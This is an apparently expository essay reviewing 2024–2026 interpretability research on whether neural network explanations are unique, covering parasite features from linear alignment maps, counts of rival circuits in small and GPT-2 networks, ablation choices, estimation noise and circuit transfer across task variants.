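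For example, in the network that scores reviews with units R, S and T, only R normally controls the output. S holds a copy of the score that the network doesn't use. But a swap along the direction halfway between S and T turns that copy into a change in T, which flips the output.

According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they exploit the network's *null space*, the set of directions that have no effect on later computation. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation may also lie partly in the null space.

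A simple example supports the reply. Suppose an earlier layer writes the score of a review into both R and S, and the output reads only R. The earlier layer then writes the score along the direction halfway between R and S. Swapping along this direction changes both units by 1 and flips the output for the right reason, although nothing reads the change in S. If we rejected every direction that overlaps with the null space, we would reject this one too.

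So Wu and colleagues seem right that using the null space is not a fault in itself. The swap through T is still misleading, because it sends the score through a unit that never carries it on ordinary inputs. Checking for swaps that push activations to values they never normally take would catch many dormant pathways, but it could miss a map that falsely connects two directions that are both active in ordinary use.

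### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues use the term *parasite feature* for a false connection that a map creates between two unrelated directions in a network. One direction separates the inputs into two classes, and the other controls the output. When the map joins them, the network seems to contain a variable that depends on the class and controls the output.

A linear map can do this because it can read from one direction and write to another. If the map gives a variable one coordinate, an interchange intervention changes the base activations as follows:

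new activations = base + [r · (source − base)] w

Here r is the direction the map reads, w is the direction it writes in, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For a rotation, r and w are the same. Other invertible linear maps allow them to differ, as long as r · w = 1.

The freedom to read and write in different directions has legitimate uses. In the adding network with units C and D, the variable x + y requires r to be (¼, ¾) and w to be (1, 1), which no rotation allows. A rule against using different directions would exclude a correct description of this very simple network along with the parasites.

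To show the danger, Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine an algorithm that no competent English speaker follows. It uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, so it would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

We can add a unit to a middle layer of a language model that handles English verbs correctly. The unit is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A map can then read a variable from this unit and write it to the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Copying that variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes "is" to "are", which wrongly suggests that gender controls the number of the verb. Real models often already contain directions that separate sentences by gender,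 so the same error can occur without an added unit.

### When a linear map can create a parasite

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a theorem about when this is possible. It requires a reading direction on which all inputs of one class score above some number d and all inputs of the other class score below −d. It also requires a steering direction with a threshold t. Scores above t on this direction must produce one output, and scores below −t must produce the other. The two directions must not be parallel, and the following inequality must hold:

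gap / spread > (max + t) / 2d

*Spread* is the largest difference in reading scores between inputs of the same class. *Max* is the largest absolute steering score of any ordinary input. *Gap* is the smallest distance between the steering score of an ordinary input and a threshold.

Suppose a network adds numbers correctly. Its reading scores are between 0.9 and 1.1 when the sum involves carrying a one, and between −1.1 and −0.9 when it doesn't. Its steering scores are always within 0.5 of zero, and the threshold is 2. Then d is 0.9, the spread is 0.2, the max is 0.5 and the gap is 1.5. The left side of the inequality is 7.5 and the right side is about 1.4, so a parasite is possible.

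To make one, the map can multiply every difference in reading scores by 3 and add the result to the steering score. A swap between classes changes the reading score by at least 1.8, so it changes the steering score by at least 5.4, well past the threshold. A swap within a class changes the steering score by at most 0.6, too little to reach the threshold. The inequality guarantees that some multiplier is large enough for the first kind of swap and small enough for the second.

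The proof also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes, a condition the theorem does not list. Copying a sentence's value into the same sentence changes nothing, so a model that continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is" disagrees with the gender algorithm before any real swap. The theorem therefore applies to addition, which good models get right, but not strictly to the gender example, where the construction guarantees the algorithm's answer only for swaps between a man and a woman.

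Rotations are safer, but not completely safe. A rotation can't amplify a difference, so a second theorem requires the classes to be much further apart, with d greater than max + t. It also limits how much activations may vary within each class. In the example above, d is 0.9 and max + t is 2.5, so this theorem would not apply.

### Parasites in language models

To test this, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activations, then allowed an invertible linear change to the first two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps gave gender more control over whether the verb was singular or plural than rotations did.

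Sutter, Yao and colleagues repeated the test in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best of the more flexible maps typically made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, while the best rotation made it about 8 times more likely. In GPT-2 medium, the best rotation made it about 13 times more likely, and the extra flexibility did not help. This may mean that rotations also find parasites in GPT-2 medium, but the researchers leave the question open. For comparison, a map trained on real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B made the intended form about 74 times more likely.

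Their test on addition is more worrying, because nobody would seriously propose the gender algorithm. A published benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones, adding the tens, and recording whether to carry a one. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of these sums right. If it uses a carry variable, then copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

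The search for an alignment for the carry failed with rotations but succeeded with slightly more flexible maps. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that Llama stores the carry in the plane identified using the more flexible map, and that rotations had been too restrictive to locate it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The model therefore hardly needed the plane to add, even though the plane was enough to control its answer.

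They also trained maps to change the answer by other amounts, and the same information about carrying could shift it by any number from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a one changes a sum by 10, not by any of these amounts. I find this more convincing than the removal test because it shows that the method would have appeared to succeed whatever effect the researchers had chosen.

In a further test, Llama judged whether short reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" were positive. A map made the judgement depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On new examples, swaps between the two topics made the intended judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other. Again, the model has no reason to use the supposed variable, here the review's topic, for the task.

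### Telling a parasite from a real feature

Both parasites and real features can give high accuracy, so Sutter, Yao and colleagues propose looking at the geometry. Their maps assign two coordinates to the supposed variable, so the result can be plotted on a plane. They choose a point in the plane, move a random input's activations to that point, and record how the output changes. Repeating this across the plane shows which regions produce which outputs. They then mark where the activations of ordinary inputs lie.

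For real subject-verb agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs, so the same direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output. For the gender and carrying tasks, the two classes of inputs were clearly separate, but both lay in a region where the output did not change. The regions that did change the output lay on either side, along a direction perpendicular to the one that separated the classes. A swap worked only because the map pushed activations out of their usual region.

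This is a sensible test, because the ordinary values of a real variable should normally help produce the network's ordinary outputs. But it only applies to a small set of coordinates that a map has already found, and it gives no way to search for the real mechanism if those coordinates are parasitic. It also relies on the idea that the reading and steering directions are *causally independent* in the network's normal operation, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave partly informal.

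They offer two signs that directions are independent. The directions may concern unrelated concepts, such as gender and verb number, or moving along one may not affect the boundary that the other controls. Directions can be independent without showing either sign. In the addition task, both directions concern carrying, so the concepts alone would not have suggested independence. Two directions may also interact in a way that the rest of the network cancels out.

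Removing the plane has a different weakness. If a network stored the carry in two places and either was sufficient, deleting one would make no difference, although both would be real. Language models do contain such redundancy, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small show. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore treat the small drop in accuracy as strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not use the plane. A parasitic result also does not show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model might store one non-linearly.

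Finding a unique alignment also doesn't rule out a parasite. If researchers agree on a class of maps, test every alignment in it, and find exactly one that fits, the explanation is identifiable by the usual definition. But that alignment could be a false connection that passes every swap, while the class contains no map for the mechanism that the network actually uses.

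## The case that one network holds many circuits for one task

Flexible alignment maps are one source of rival explanations, but rivals also appear under the simplest possible mapping, where a unit stands for 1 if its activation is above some threshold and 0 if it is below. Méloux and colleagues showed this by counting the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

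The main example in Méloux and colleagues' paper is a network that computes *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two middle layers of three units each, and one output. Researchers can explain such a network by finding a circuit and then working out what its parts do, or by starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that each approach allows.

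To find circuits, they tested every subset of the network's units and connections by deleting everything else and running what was left on the test data. They counted a subset as a perfect circuit if it got every answer right, and they found 85. They then interpreted each circuit one unit at a time, starting near the inputs, by matching each unit to a logic gate, such as AND or OR, applied to the values of the units that feed into it. Often several gates fitted a unit's activations, and each choice led to further choices in the next layer. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

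To look for algorithms, they took two formulas that build exclusive-or out of simpler gates. They tried assigning each formula's intermediate gates to different units, and tested every assignment with interchange interventions. The two formulas had 159 perfect mappings between them, meaning mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and both formulas had some. (This count leaves out any mapping that a larger perfect mapping contains. Méloux and colleagues call the remaining ones minimal.)

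They then trained many more networks on various gates. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are too low, because here they searched only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

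The counts fell as a network had to compute more gates at once, though only up to four gates. The drop probably occurred because computing more gates leaves a network less spare capacity. Training the networks more thoroughly reduced the counts only a little. Méloux and colleagues also found many circuits in a larger network they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

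*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* investigates when circuits are unique, again in small networks that compute logic gates. Wider middle layers led to many more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly linked to uniqueness. Simpler tasks led to networks with one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits, so a network may have many circuits even when it has only one pathway.

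### What the rival readings disagree about

Many of the 45,543 readings may conflict less than one would expect from the total. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another exclusive-or network. One unit in the first middle layer stands for "the inputs are not both 1" in half of these readings and "neither input is 1" in the other half.

The two readings conflict because the thresholds they list each reduce three levels of activation to two values. The unit's activation is high when both inputs are 0, medium when one is 1, and low when both are 1. A threshold between low and medium gives one reading, and a threshold between medium and high gives the other. The activation seems to track how many inputs are 1.

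Other readings differ only in a situation that no input produces. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives the two values "not both" and "neither". In one reading it copies "not both", and in another it computes "not both, or neither". If neither input is 1, then they are not both 1, so the two readings agree on every input. A researcher could tell them apart only by setting "neither" to 1 and "not both" to 0 by hand. Chalmers's conditionals cover states like this, so by his standard the two readings can't both be right.

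Some rival algorithms also look like one algorithm in different notation. In the same network, 4 of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried had perfect mappings. Two of these are "at least one input is 1, and they are not both 1" and "it is false that both are 1 or that neither is". They use the same units, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 on those units turns one formula into the other. The mappings do differ in location, however, because either of two units can be mapped to "at least one input is 1".

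The 85 circuits also overlap. The search covered every subset of the network, so the whole network should be one of the 85, and it contains all the others.

Stricter tests can rule out some candidate circuits. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* describes a similar toy network in which even unusual inputs could not distinguish the two best circuits. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, from the same series, finds that counterfactual tests, which examine what would have happened in a particular run if something had been different, distinguish circuits better than observation or intervention alone.

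### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for circuits that differ from each other as much as possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They treated the model as a graph in which each edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one, and looked for standalone circuits, which must do the task when every edge outside the circuit carries zero.

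Chen and colleagues' search gives each edge a score that determines whether the circuit keeps it. Training adjusts the scores so that the circuit does the task with few edges and the rest of the model fails without it. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for each edge that circuit had used.

On the indirect object task, this produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They share only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits with at least 91% accuracy shared between 5% and 11% of their edges.

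Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. We can check this for A and B. Their reported densities imply that the model has about 32,500 edges. If someone chose 1,158 of them at random and then, separately, another 1,289, the two sets would share about

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges,

which is 1.9% of the edges in either set. The real overlap is about twice that, even though the search penalised overlap. Without the penalty, two runs that differed only in their random starting values shared 18.5% of their edges, or roughly ten times the chance level.

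The two circuits also share 64% of the heads and other components that appear in either one. But each circuit uses around 70% of all the components, so two random selections of those sizes would share about 54%. In any case, shared components are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components are consistent from one example to another but are not specific to a task.

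Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits chose the right name 99.6% of the time on average, but only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence against what they call the *functional anisotropy hypothesis*, the assumption that each ability of a model belongs to a unique or nearly unique mechanism.

The circuits have only 11 edges in common, but 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have none. The random circuits would also use about 14,300 different edges in total, nearly twice as many as the real circuits did, so the search kept drawing on a limited pool. With everything else set to zero, the 11 common edges are enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

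### Different sums with the same total

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to a model's score for the right answer, and a circuit's score is the sum of these amounts. If eight edges contribute 1 through 8, the circuit with edges 1, 4, 6 and 7 and the circuit with edges 2, 3, 5 and 8 share no edges but both score 18.

A real model has an enormous number of subsets of edges, and small differences in score don't change which answer scores highest. If there are more subsets than distinguishable outcomes, at least two subsets must have the same outcome, just as at least two people in a group of 367 must share a birthday. If there are far more subsets than outcomes, some pair with the same outcome must also share few edges.

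This makes redundancy plausible, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 is redundant in this way. An outcome is the whole list of scores on all the test sentences, so the number of possible outcomes in the proof at least doubles with each sentence. The proof treats each attention head, and each of the other main components, as a single edge. GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 of these, and therefore at most 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. With 156 or more test sentences, the condition that the proof needs can't hold. (The finer graph in the experiments has many more edges, which would allow more sentences. Two subsets may also match without any guarantee, because the sentences resemble one another.)

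Two circuits with the same scores could also both be wrong. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a circuit's scores stay close to the full model's, which is much of what needs proving. They also assume that contributions add up on the inputs in question. That is reasonable for small changes to a model, but keeping only 3% or 4% of the edges to make a standalone circuit is a very large change.

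The additive picture has better support for small groups of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests it with two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). The experiment copies the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a run on a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" (Simba). The model then usually answers the simpler question instead, which never happens when the 12 neurons are random.

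With only 12 neurons, all 4,096 subsets could be tested. On the Lion King question, copying four neurons was enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba". The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, although the real effects were usually somewhat smaller.

Across the three models, copying all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model favored the right answer by a small margin, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was large. The cutoff between small and large was chosen after some of the data had been seen, so this difference is only suggestive. But it makes sense that more subsets can change a close decision than a clear one. If so, whether a group of neurons looks unique depends partly on the size of the margin.

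### A core of three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges for the smallest set that could still do the indirect object task. They found three edges that form a chain from the input to a component in the first layer, then to one attention head in a late layer, and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, the chain chooses the right name 86.7% of the time.

They also removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

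| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that no single edge is indispensable, and conclude that even the core is not a canonical mechanism. But the table also shows that the model needs at least one of a particular pair of edges. With both removed, its accuracy is 31%, which is worse than guessing between two names, so the damaged model tends to choose the wrong one.

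In a simple chain, cutting one link would do as much damage as cutting two. Here, other routes must be able to make up for one missing link, but it isn't obvious why they fail when a second link of the same chain is missing.

Deleting all three edges from working circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they found good circuits for each of the two word orders separately.

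The chain also probably doesn't do the task the way the full model does. An attention head has some inputs that determine which words it attends to, and another that determines what it copies from them. The chain supplies only the input that determines what the head copies. With the others at zero, the head can't distinguish between words, so it attends to all of them equally and a name that occurs twice has twice the influence.

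Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a "negative" name mover, which lowers the score of a name it attends to. The chain therefore probably works by counting, lowering the scores of both names but lowering the repeated name's more, so that the right name scores higher. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to the right name and lowers its score. If this explanation is correct, setting everything else to zero made the head produce the right answer, which it normally opposes.

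### Many mechanisms or one with spare parts

Suppose a mechanism has ten steps, and either of two parts can perform each step. A search for the smallest working circuit would keep one part per step, and its random starting values might determine which. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits, and some pairs have no part in common. The network still has one mechanism, with a spare for every part, so it would be misleading to count these circuits as 1,024 mechanisms.

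Low overlap between circuits does not show whether a network has several separate mechanisms or one redundant mechanism. A better test would be to combine the early steps of one circuit with the late steps of another. If most combinations work, the parts are interchangeable, and the circuits are naturally described as one redundant mechanism. If they fail, the circuits may pass information along in different codes, which would be a reason to count them separately.

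Chen and colleagues' own results are evidence against A and B being fully separate mechanisms. If they were separate, the model could still use B to do the task after A was deleted. Deleting A leaves 93% of B's edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. The search was designed to find circuits whose removal has this effect. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or other parts of the model stop B from working when A is gone.

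The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a known form of redundancy. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar *hydra effect*, in which ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups, because backups stay largely inactive until something fails, whereas their circuits are all active when the model runs normally. A standalone test can't establish this, since it sets more than 95% of the edges to zero. If the tested circuit lacks the usual name movers, the model is damaged in the way that makes backups take over. Finding out which circuits are normally active would require measuring their contributions in the intact model.

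*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites some evidence of parallel activity in a larger model. In a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B, several pathways produced the answer at the same time while the model reasoned step by step.

Redundancy also affects what an experiment can detect. Researchers can corrupt one component in a normal run (*noising*) or restore one component in a corrupted run (*denoising*). Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one of them changes nothing, because the other still works, but restoring either one brings back the answer. If both heads are necessary, corrupting either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't help. A researcher who uses only noising will therefore overlook redundant parts, and one who uses only denoising will overlook parts that have to work together.

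### How the test affects the number of circuits

The choice of ablation also affects how much circuits vary. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, works backwards from a model's output and removes every edge that has little effect on it. The order in which it visits the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues varied this order on the indirect object task, replacing removed edges either with zeros or with their values on another sentence.

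They also tried a method called edge pruning with two targets. The first required the circuit only to favour the right name, while the second required it to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

| Method and condition | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC, values from another sentence | 174 | 608 | 29% |
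| Edge pruning, right name only | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge pruning, all next words | 226 | 787 | 29% |

With edge pruning, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 0.06 to 0.34 when the circuits had to match the full output. The rise was similar on a code-completion task, from 0.11 to 0.34.

Chen and colleagues think the stricter target only makes the method seem stable, because it forces circuits to keep edges that serve the model's general output rather than the task. That may explain part of the increase. But the looser target also admits circuits that pick the right name in a way the model doesn't, as the three-edge chain probably does. A circuit that must also get the probability of every other word right is less able to use such shortcuts. The looser target is appropriate if the claim is only that certain edges are enough to choose the right name, and many circuits meet it.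 The stricter target seems better for a claim about how GPT-2 chooses the name, and it leaves much less disagreement.

The two kinds of ablation similarly correspond to different questions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, a post about a paper with the same title, states that "The ablation determines the task." Substituting a value from another sentence preserves whatever the two sentences have in common, such as their grammar, so the circuit has to supply only the information about names. With zeros, the circuit also has to make the model produce a name in the first place.

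Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined three published circuits and found that the circuits' scores depended heavily on how they were tested. Under a more precise test, the circuit for the indirect object task reproduced the model's behaviour much less well than its discoverers had reported.

Setting neurons to zero can even make them look important when they carry no information about the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports this for 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's lead for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from another question had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model seems to rely on the neurons as a constant, which setting them to zero removes.

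The choice of what replaces an ablated component's output affects which circuit researchers find. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the constant value that reduces the model's performance least, and reports smaller circuits with fewer errors than earlier types of ablation produced. But a replacement chosen this way could also hide a component's role.

### How much of the variation is noise

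Circuits may also differ because the search for them is unreliable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample. They measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one input at a time, and found that it typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. Estimates from a popular shortcut, which uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, varied even more, often by more than their average size.

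They then drew 100 new samples from the original data, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit using each sample. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, and it was lower in the larger models. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

Changing the method's settings could matter even more. When the task was to complete a date range with a later year, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in a small Llama model. The circuits shared only three edges, yet each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs.

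But many of the circuits in this study worked badly. On the indirect object task, circuits from the same Llama model disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of sentences. If two circuits both fail at a task, their differences aren't evidence that the model has two ways of doing it. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with a lack of identifiability but doesn't prove it, because better estimates or more data might remove some of the variation.

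Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that better estimates help. The standard method changes a corrupted input into the real one in small steps, then scores each edge by multiplying its total change in activation by the average sensitivity of the output. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, when the sensitivity is 5, and rises to 10 in the second, when the sensitivity is 1. The standard score is 10 × 3 = 30, but the activation changed only when the sensitivity was 1, so its effect was 10. Wu and colleagues multiply the change in each step by the sensitivity in that step, which gives the correct score of 10. In their experiments, circuits from different samples of data then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

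They also find that a circuit that works well on average can score terribly on a particular sentence, but that this variation is mostly harmless. The score is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so a small difference can look large when the model's effect is small. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, the circuit seems to be wrong by 400%, though the difference is only 0.04. Variation from rephrasing the sentences was much harder to reduce, and they attribute it to the model itself.

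Circuits with different edges may still produce similar directions for steering a model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in Gemma-2-2B to find directions that make the model less toxic or less inclined to flatter its users. Circuits from two samples of data had an edge overlap of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for flattery, but the resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means identical. This is partly because each direction is an average over many features, so the exact choice of edges has little effect on it.

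Some researchers now try to make stability a requirement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will not change when the examples that define a concept change slightly. Such guarantees would deal with noise, but a stable method can still miss other circuits. For example, if Chen and colleagues' search always began with the same random values and had no penalty on overlap, it would return the same circuit every time, and a researcher who used it would never see the others.

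## Whether one circuit serves all inputs of a task

Researchers usually find a circuit using a few hundred sentences built from a handful of templates, then describe it as the circuit for the whole task, including inputs that nobody has tested. GPT-2 small has many circuits that overlap little for the same sentences about John and Mary, and the circuit may also differ when the sentences change.

A circuit with a good average score can still fail on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) lists the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. In one task, the model reads the first line of a Python function and has to name the function's arguments in order. On one of the worst inputs, the model correctly continued with "node", but the circuit gave a higher probability to "file", which does not occur in that function. That name came from a second input,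 which was used to supply the activations outside the circuit.

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how common such problems are. One found a single mechanism for all the inputs tested, while the other found that circuits often fail on variants of their own task.

### Rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* holds the task fixed and changes only how common the words are. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, then a sixth, then ten more as a distraction. It then repeats the first five, and the model should produce the sixth. The words' meanings don't matter, so the same rule works for rare and common words.

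The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The training text is public, so they could count how often each word occurs in it. They sorted words into four bands, each covering about a 3.5-fold range of frequency, and matched the bands for word length because rare words tend to be longer. A fifth set drew on all four bands, favouring common words as real text does. They ran ACDC on each model with three samples of data for each set, which produced 75 circuits.

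These circuits looked somewhat specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, while two circuits for different bands shared 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models.

The researchers took the edges found for all five sets, added the edges found for only one set, and measured accuracy on every set. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own set and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. The gain on other sets was 97% of the gain on the edges' own set in Pythia-1.4B, and between 81% and 96% in the other four models.

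The remaining advantage disappears with zero ablation, but this is weak evidence in the three largest models because their circuits hardly work when everything else is set to zero. Only about 1% of the set-specific edges appeared in all three samples, which is stronger evidence, so most of these edges probably reflect chance in the search. In every model except the smallest, the edges found for at least three of the five sets alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

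A method that never detects specialisation would give the same result, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt; after another, it must ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In these six models, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits for the same rule.

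Interchange interventions provide weaker support. Swapping whole activation vectors between bands made the output follow the source at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But the researchers made these swaps at the position where the model makes its prediction, and at the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the network. By then the model may already have computed the answer, and copying an answer changes the output however the model computed it.

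The circuits also show which connections matter, but not at which word in the sentence they matter. If the network used the same connection for rare and common words but at different places in the sentence, a transferred circuit would still include it.

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement. Edges specific to one band helped other bands 94% to 99% as much as they helped their own band. Only one of the five models showed a reliable advantage for a circuit's own band, and that advantage was 1.9 points.

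### How strictly to run a circuit

These results depend on running only the edges that the search selected, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls *edge-level* evaluation. Many studies use a looser *source-level* evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected edge. If the search selects one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 49.

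For the edges common to all five sets, source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. This looser test can make an incomplete circuit look complete. It also hides differences between circuits, since two circuits that use different edges from the same components become identical once the test restores the other edges from those components.

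### Variants of one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the sentences more substantially. They studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks: the indirect object task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and *entity binding*, as in "The coin is in box K, the lamp is in box T. Box K contains the".

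They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. Some add a third person or more boxes, some change the word order, and others replace names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they used gradients to estimate the importance of every edge and kept the top 5%.

They scored a circuit by how strongly it favours the right answer over a wrong one:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

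The baseline is the model's result when every component takes its value from a corrupted input. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline. A circuit fails to transfer to another variant if it scores lower on that variant than the variant's own circuit does, and the gap is larger than the choice of test sentences would explain. For example, when Qwen had to name the item in the last of eight boxes, the circuit for the last box scored 0.93 and the circuit for the first box scored 0.27.

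| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%) transfer both ways. This total mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. In the other three tasks combined, 15 of 35 pairs transfer both ways.

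Some of the failures may also come from the search for circuits. The allowance for noise covers the choice of test sentences but not the choice of sentences used to find the circuit, and circuits found from two halves of the same variant's data overlapped by only 0.58. In GPT-2, the circuit for active sentences that mention the giver first scores 0.85 on passive sentences, while the passive sentences' own circuit scores 0.52 on them. The passive circuit scores 0.72 on the active sentences. This counts as a failure because it is below 0.85, even though the circuit does better on the active sentences than on the passive ones it came from. The simplest explanation is that one search found a better circuit than the other.

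The rule may also be too lenient, because it penalises only low scores. Qwen's circuit for the last box scores 1.22 on questions about the first box, which counts as a success even though the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows that the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small outperforms the full model on sentences that repeat both "John" and "Mary", because the circuit misses one of the repetitions. Only the second "John" is connected to the circuit's duplicate token heads, so those heads cannot detect that "Mary" also occurs twice. The full model detects both repetitions, which makes the task harder. Connecting the second "Mary" to those heads as well brought the circuit closest to the model's behaviour. The corrected circuit reuses every component of the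 original and adds ten edges.

### What a transfer test can show

The small adding network shows how these outcomes can arise. If z is always 0 in the data, the smallest circuit needs only unit A, which adds x and y. If all three numbers vary, it also needs unit B, which copies z. The larger circuit works on both kinds of input, but the smaller one outputs 3 instead of 6 on (1, 2, 3). Transfer in only one direction can mean that some inputs need an extra part. Rai and colleagues say it may also mean that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap, and the results on passive sentences suggest that an unsuccessful circuit search can produce the same pattern.

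Now suppose one dataset always has z = 0 and another always has x = y = 0. The first gives a circuit with only A, and the second gives a circuit with only B. Although the network carries out the same steps on every input, neither circuit works on the other dataset, since the circuit with A outputs 0 on (0, 0, 3) and the circuit with B outputs 0 on (1, 2, 0).

So failure in both directions does not prove that a network uses two algorithms, although Rai and colleagues reasonably treat it as their strongest evidence. Three of their seven cases come from changing names to letters, where transfer failed in both directions in all three models. The transferred circuits in the seven cases still scored between 0.39 and 0.96. Circuits for different tasks sometimes did far worse. For example, Llama's addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding. The variants therefore probably share much of their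 mechanism.

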